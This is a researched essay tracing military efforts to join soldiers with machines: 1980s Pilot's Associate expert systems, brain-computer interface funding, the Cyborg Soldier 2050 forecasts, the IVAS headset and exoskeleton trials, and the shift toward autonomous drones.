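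Suppose the aircraft's sensors detect a missile. The situation module uses their signals to estimate where the missile is coming from and how soon it will arrive. The equipment module reports that a fuel valve is stuck but that the flares, which decoy heat-seeking missiles, are ready. The tactics module proposes a hard turn and a release of flares. The mission module checks whether the aircraft can still reach its target after the turn and, if it can't, draws up a new plan. The interface then presents the proposal to the pilot, who may follow it or do something else.

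That last step was difficult because each expert system had a separate objective, so the pilot could receive conflicting advice. One module might recommend turning away from the missile while another recommended holding course for the target. Lockheed's solution was a "plan and goal graph", which set out the plans that could serve each of the pilot's goals. The software used the graph to infer what the pilot was trying to do and to give advice that suited that goal.

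In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated the system in a cockpit simulation. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission, advised on evasive action and deployed flares. But it took 180 minutes to compute a 30-minute flight. At that rate, advice a pilot needed within two seconds would have taken twelve. The developers weren't alarmed, because they hadn't used the fastest computers available and expected them to improve, which they did. In November 1989 a second demonstration showed the system working with less perfect sensor data, and the Air Force began preparing it for real aircraft.

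By about 1991 it was clear that the project would not reach its goal. The remaining problem was that the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft in relation to one another, and faster computers couldn't solve it. The tactics module would therefore be giving advice without an adequate model of the fight. Sheila Banks, the Air Force's chief engineer on the project, and Carl Lizza, its programme manager, wrote in 1991 that the project "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They added that nobody had adequate methods for checking that such a system's knowledge was correct.

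Banks and Lizza still thought the project had served its purpose, because one of its goals was to show researchers what was missing. The Good Science Project largely agrees. That is a reasonable standard for a research agency, but it is much easier to meet than the one Cooper set when he pitched the applications to politicians as what they were paying for.

The Navy's system did much better. Its developers installed it in a room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the headquarters received, and let experienced officers criticise it. By 1987 it had cut some tasks from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes. It was the same general kind of software, but its users could wait an hour and a half for an answer.

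In *Strategic Computing*, the historians Roland and Shiman (2002) criticise DARPA's management of the whole programme because it started the applications before the basic research meant to support them, and funded that research last. Their clearest case is the self-driving vehicle. Extra public demonstrations forced its builders to use off-the-shelf parts, and shadows, tracked-in dirt and low autumn sun interfered with its vision system. The Pilot's Associate had a similar gap between research and applications, because its managers had no authority over the researchers whose results they needed. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before Roland and Shiman had finished. They never got complete access to DARPA's records, and found that even the programme's veterans disagreed about what it had achieved.

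Gray assessed the Strategic Computing Program in 1988, when it was four years old. He called it only a small part of the military's work on artificial intelligence, and was more interested in the wider effects of its machines than in whether they would work. He asked what parts industry and the universities were playing in high-technology war, how such weapons affected policy, and what military computing meant for the future of war and for how people define themselves. The first question was a good one, because eight companies and university teams were working on Lockheed's contract alone. The question about the future of war and how people define themselves doesn't depend on any single machine, so the failure of the Pilot's Associate could not answer it.

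### The version that flew

The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which Boeing developed, got further. Warwick describes its flight tests in an AH-64D Apache attack helicopter in the late 1990s. The system combined data from the helicopter's own sensors and from outside sources, looked for anything that affected the mission and recommended a response. If it detected an air-defence unit, it worked out a new route. On a reconnaissance mission, the new route would be the one that gave the helicopter the best chance of seeing the target and the least chance of being seen. The system also filled in position reports and asked the pilot for a yes or no before sending them.

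The Army then planned to combine this software with a display that used eye-safe lasers to project images onto the pilot's retinas, and with a vest that vibrated against the stomach when the aircraft's nose dropped. Scott Dennis, the lead engineer, wanted flying a mission to be "more like walking", without the pilot consciously reasoning about each step. Clynes and Kline had wanted something similar for astronauts. But the Army conceded that its new cockpit might never enter service in that form.

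### Futurist II

The idea of putting electronics inside the pilot came up at Futurist II, the 1985 conference where Susan Shwartz heard about the chip in a dog's brain. Stars and Stripes' *Sci-fi gives Air Force a peek of future* (1985) announced it as a three-day meeting of 40 to 50 people at a conference centre near Wright-Patterson. Its organiser, Stan Tremaine, ran development planning at the base and had served on the engineering committee for the 1982 study. A year earlier he had said that computers would never replace "that mass of neurons we call a brain".

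The Press' *'Brainstorming' conference* (1987), a news-agency story based on the San Jose Mercury News, reports that workshop participants considered, among other ideas, putting computer chips in human brains, genetically re-engineering recruits into better pilots, and using chimpanzees with brain implants as expendable crews. They also discussed running computers by thought, throwing meteors at ships, and designing "diseases" that would eat enemy computers. The workshop's report carried a disclaimer that the ideas did not reflect Air Force policy or plans. But the Air Force also produced an unreleased second report on the ideas it considered worth further study.

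ARPA had already spent years funding one of these ideas, the control of computers by thought. The news story gives no budget or laboratory for the chimpanzees or the altered recruits. Gray found that the conference had a budget of $44,105, about one five-hundredth of the Pilot's Associate contracts. Getting an idea onto an Air Force list wasn't difficult. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF in the Twenty-first Century*, the Air Force sifted more than 2,000 ideas in eight months for Forecast II, its 1986 technology survey.

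The evidence for the dog experiments is harder to judge. The Mercury News reported as fact that Air Force scientists had implanted chips in dogs' brains, aiming to give pilots "an extra sensing organ". Its story appeared two years before Shwartz wrote to Gray, so her letter isn't the only evidence. But both accounts may come from the same conference talk, and the news story doesn't name a laboratory either.

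### Contact and advice

All of these devices stayed outside the pilot's body. The EEG made the closest physical connection, with electrodes that picked up brain activity through the scalp, but it stayed in the laboratory. The helmet sight linked the pilot's head movements to the aircraft's weapons and went into service. The Super Cockpit's helmet and the Army's vibrating vest would also have sent information back through the pilot's eyes, ears and skin. Voice control needed only a microphone. The two Pilot's Associates mainly gave advice, using the cockpit's existing displays and controls, and left the fighting decisions to the pilot.

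## Did the military drive cyborg technology, and did the cyborg soldier arrive?

The US military paid for important early work on joining people to machines, but health agencies, Chinese science funders and private investors now play a larger part, at least in brain-computer interfaces. The soldier Gray imagined in 1989 hadn't arrived by December 2026. Some special operations troops wore sensors that monitored their bodies. Headsets and exoskeletons were mostly still being tested, and brain implants for healthy soldiers were still only predicted. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was planning a new command for uncrewed machines.

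### Who pays for the technology

In 1994 Gray claimed that cyborgs were possible only because of military technology. Brain-computer interfaces, which let a person and a computer communicate directly through brain signals, offer a good test of this claim because scientists name their funders in their papers. *Scientific and Technological Developments in Brain-Computer Interfaces* ranks funders by the number of papers they supported between 2015 and 2025. China's National Natural Science Foundation comes first with 2,081. The US Department of Health and Human Services is second with 718, including 710 from its National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Pentagon is further down the top ten, but more than 6% of its papers are among the most-cited 1%, about twice the health department's share. The Pentagon seems to back fewer but more influential papers, although it may just be choosing laboratories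 that were already strong.

Research on implants follows a similar pattern. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that the US government is the most frequent public funder, with large contributions from the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, the Department of Veterans Affairs and DARPA. These implants are for people who have lost the ability to move, so even DARPA's money in this field goes largely to restoring function.

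Funding has also shifted towards business. The BRAIN Initiative's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Congress gave it $429 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *February 2026* (2026). Three companies raised nearly $1.2 billion in about eight months: Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, and BrainCo and Merge Labs raised $286.3 million and $252 million the following January, by Neurotech Reports' count. The comparison is rough, since the BRAIN Initiative funds much besides interfaces and the companies will spend their money over several years. Papers are also a poor measure of what companies do. Neuralink, for instance, has shown its implant working in a livestream instead of a journal.

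A defender of Gray could answer that medicine wants to restore what patients have lost, while only the military wants to enhance the healthy. DARPA's N3 programme fits that description. The agency's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes nonsurgical, two-way brain interfaces for "able-bodied service members", to be used for tasks such as controlling drones. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* reports that the agency funded six groups and wanted results in four years. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* quotes the official who launched N3 as saying that future conflicts might move too fast for people to manage with existing technology. Gray attributed almost exactly this reasoning to the military in 1989.

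But the military is no longer alone in pursuing that goal. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, wants to connect people with artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The company's investors are betting that healthy people will want to augment their brains, and perhaps feel compelled to.

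Gray's claim is strongest where military money came early or paid for something that companies wouldn't yet risk. One example is BISC, a paper-thin chip with 65,536 electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain. According to neurosec's *Neurotechnology in 2025*, a DARPA-funded group of academics unveiled it in December 2025. Powered exoskeletons are another example. Laser Wars, a newsletter on military technology, traces the American work to Serge Zaroodny, who began studying how to augment soldiers' bodies at an Army laboratory in 1951. Heinlein published *Starship Troopers* eight years later, so the novel can't have given the Army the idea. In 2001 DARPA awarded $50 million for exoskeleton prototypes.

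Headset technology has lately moved from commercial products to the military. The Army built its first augmented-reality headset on Microsoft's commercial HoloLens, and one of the companies working on its replacement uses glasses designed with Meta and Oakley. The armed forces are still an important customer, but much of the technology they want to attach to soldiers now starts as a consumer product.

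### Military authors take up the word

Military institutions had tended to avoid the word "cyborg", but some people who worked for them later adopted it. In *The Soldier-Cyborg Transformation*, written at the Army War College, Gagliano (1998) asked how combining soldiers with machines would affect the ethics of war between 2025 and 2030. Gagliano, a lieutenant colonel and a doctor, cited Gray's *Cyborg Handbook* for the story of the first cyborg rat.

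Gagliano argued that a "cyborg-soldier" who feels secure might behave more ethically, because a soldier who is likely to survive a mistake can wait to find out whether the person approaching is a threat. Gray feared nearly the opposite, that a shielded soldier would fight with less restraint. Both could be right, because they were thinking of different kinds of protection. Gagliano was especially concerned with fighting at close range, where a soldier in armour can still see the other person's face. Gray was thinking of the protection that distance gives a pilot, who sees only a radar pulse.

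The paper's main example doesn't help the argument much. During the 1991 Gulf War, a little girl and an old man discovered American special operations soldiers hiding deep in Iraq. The soldiers let them live, which endangered the team and led to a fight in which the soldiers killed many more people. They spared the two civilians even though they were far from secure themselves. The story better supports Gagliano's other demand, that soldiers and their leaders keep their freedom of choice. Gagliano admits that this freedom makes soldiers less predictable, but argues that responsibility means nothing without it.

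That demand mattered because Gagliano thought it might become possible to change soldiers' values for the length of a mission through a "temporary override of autonomy". The paper also warns that if machines keep American losses low, a government has less need to win public support before going to war. A more ethical soldier might therefore fight in wars the public never really agreed to.

Two decades later the Pentagon had a study group working on the subject. In *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019) forecast machines that would be physically part of the body and raise its abilities above normal. They excluded pacemakers and similar devices, so their definition of a cyborg is much narrower than Gray's. The group first ranked nine abilities by how much an improvement would matter in battle, with situational awareness at the top and the sense of smell at the bottom.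 It then wrote four scenarios, discussed them with panels of specialists over several months, and presented the results to a workshop of 50 experts, who voted and commented anonymously. The forecasts are expert opinion, and the report carries a disclaimer that they aren't official policy.

The group judged four enhancements feasible by 2050. The first is an eye that sees beyond the visible spectrum and picks out targets, and the second is hearing that blocks gunfire and amplifies faint sounds. The third is a network of optical threads under the skin that makes muscles contract with pulses of light. It could move a soldier's limbs through an unfamiliar task, so that a novice performed like a professional. This network is closer to Gray's idea of a soldier as a programmable component than anything in the cockpit programmes of the 1980s. The fourth, which the group considered revolutionary,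 is a brain implant that sends and receives data, linking soldiers to drones, weapons and each other.

Emanuel and colleagues expected restoration to lead to enhancement. They reasoned that few people would give up a healthy eye, but a soldier who had lost one might accept a replacement better than the original. They also predicted that civilian demand would largely drive the technology and that defence would not lead the market in its later stages. This prediction is strong evidence against the view that the military leads, because they had good reason to stress the military's importance.

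Emanuel and colleagues made seven recommendations. The Pentagon should study attitudes to enhancement around the world, discuss with allies how enhanced forces would work together, update its legal and ethical rules, hold war games, support a national effort to stay ahead of China, and test the safety of these devices before issuing them and for years afterwards. The seventh was to reverse the "negative cultural narratives" that films and books had spread. The group wanted the public to have a more realistic picture, and said that better-informed people would also raise valid concerns. But a department that hopes to use a technology is badly placed to decide which fears about it are distorted. The group was more careful about foreign rivals, noting that nobody had verified the common belief that America's adversaries have fewer scruples about enhancement.

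Six years later, two members of that group, Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), described a system already in use with special operations forces in *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*. Its 25 miniature sensors record heart rate, signs of stress and fatigue, and nearby hazards. They called the system an essential first phase of "cyborg integration" and proposed adding devices that would act on the readings. One would calm an overstressed soldier by stimulating the vagus nerve, which helps regulate the heart. Another would pass a weak current through the skull to sharpen concentration. A third would detect a chemical weapon, inject an antidote and adjust the dose as the body responded.

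Clynes and Kline sketched this loop in 1960, though their rat had only a pump. The soldiers of 2025 have sensors but no pump to respond to the readings, so the body and the equipment still don't regulate each other. Giordano and DiEuliis have a stake in the idea, since their research group proposed a similar sensing network to DARPA about fifteen years earlier. But they took the dangers seriously, warning that an enemy might track soldiers by their data or falsify it, and that automatic treatment raises questions about consent, whether the effects can be reversed, and what happens to people after they leave the service.

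### What soldiers had by 2026

The headset came closest to being issued widely. In 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion over ten years, for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). Its display was meant to show soldiers navigation, night vision and the view from a weapon's sight. The Army bought 5,000 headsets in 2022 and 5,000 of an improved version in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). Users reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. According to Army Times (2026), an Army evaluation found the headsets hard to wear and no better than existing equipment, and nearly 10,000 of them will stay in storage. The Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion, according to Task & Purpose.

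Gray described an army that remade soldiers to suit its weapons, but in this case the headset gave soldiers eyestrain and nausea, and the Army abandoned it. Army officials could have foreseen the problem. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they had never defined how acceptable the headset had to be to its users, and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a device soldiers might not want to wear.

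The Army is still pursuing the idea, though. Under the successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, it awarded contracts worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up. Both companies' devices are still prototypes. Army Rangers tried Anduril's first version in the summer of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). The display weighs about 110 grams, and the company says it has cut some tasks from 21 button presses to two. Anduril plans to deliver 170 prototypes of a second version, and the Army might choose a model for production in fiscal 2028. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Rivet had delivered 70 prototypes by October.

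Exoskeletons have a longer record of failure. In the 1960s General Electric's Hardiman was supposed to let its wearer haul a thousand pounds, but it moved violently and uncontrollably at more than two miles an hour. Special Operations Command started an armoured suit in 2013, brought in more than a hundred companies and universities, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to field the result. Laser Wars argues that the designs now making progress are light, need little or no power and support one part of the body. One of them is an unpowered suit called SABER, which more than 100 soldiers tried at three posts. It is meant to reduce back strain, and low back injuries cause over a million lost or limited duty days a year in the Army, according to the U.S. Army's *Army, academia collaborate on exoskeleton to reduce Soldier injuries*.

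Laser Wars identifies only one large purchase, the 470 related suits that Australia's air force bought for its cargo handlers. American units have only run trials. These suits do join person and machine, but they help a healthy person lift without injury, which is very different from what the battlesuits of science fiction do. In 2024, the US Army told the newsletter that it still hadn't decided on the main purpose of a military exoskeleton.

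Soldiers were taking drugs against fatigue long before Gray wrote. At various times since the 1960s, the US Air Force has let aircrew take amphetamines to stay awake on long missions, but a person still decides when to take them. The automatic dosing that Giordano and DiEuliis describe would remove that decision, but it remains a proposal.

The Army is testing wearable sensors for its wider force. The U.S. Army's *4ID successfully tests new technology to triage and evacuate Soldiers* describes an exercise in January and February 2026 in which the 4th Infantry Division used them to sort and track simulated casualties. The division fed the results into its command software so that commanders could see who needed evacuating and how urgently. Computers also monitored the soldier in Gray's 1989 picture, and this is now the part of it closest to routine. These trials had a medical purpose, but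 a commander who can see that a soldier is wounded could also see that one is tired or afraid.

Brain-computer interfaces are the furthest from military use. Emanuel and colleagues expected specialised operators, such as pilots and special forces, to be using implants by 2030. That is about four years away, and no healthy soldier is publicly known to operate an aircraft or weapon through one. In 2019 the group noted that researchers didn't know whether the brain would return to its earlier state after an implant was removed. A soldier would need a very good reason to accept that risk, and by 2026 the armed forces had found another way to deal with the body's limits.

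### Leaving the vehicle

Gagliano had also expected this, predicting in the 1998 paper that armed forces would turn to robots and unmanned aircraft as the public became less willing to accept deaths. Moving the pilot to the ground removes one of the main reasons for altering pilots' bodies.

Remote control doesn't remove the case for connecting soldiers more closely to machines, however. Emanuel and colleagues complained that drone operators had to use complicated workstations that could show only limited information, and they proposed the brain implant as the solution. DARPA also had drone control in mind for its N3 headset. Someone who steers every movement of a distant machine has much the same problem as the overloaded fighter pilot of the 1980s, though without the danger.

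Machines that steer themselves weaken that case. In the summer of 2026, Anduril won the Air Force's contract for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft designed to fly with crewed fighters. Weeks later, the company was offering the Army an autonomous "wingman" for its helicopters, according to Novelly (2026), in *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*. These designs give the machine its own aircraft, whereas the Pilot's Associate had put an electronic adviser in the pilot's cockpit. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, similarly wants infantry soldiers to use smart glasses to give orders to an AI agent, which would command the drones. A person who only has to state a goal can do so by voice and has little need for an implant.

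The Pentagon is now reorganising around such machines. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, though according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no law came. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The cyborg soldier of 1989 does not suit that aim, because his implants, drugs and sealed vehicle would make him one of the most expensive things on the battlefield.

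Remote pilots don't refute Gray's later position, since he had counted tele-operators as cyborg soldiers by 2003. Marra's infantryman is harder to fit to that position, because the soldier sets the goal but the agent and its drones make the adjustments that make the system self-regulating. If a drone chooses and attacks its own targets after launch, the person who launched it is no more part of the loop than someone who sets a thermostat and leaves the house. Calling that person a cyborg would remove most of the meaning from Gray's term, and Masters's description of the machine as the one that acts would be more accurate.

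It isn't settled how many of the new command's machines will work that way. For now the command needs people, and one of the first tasks in the November memo was to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics.
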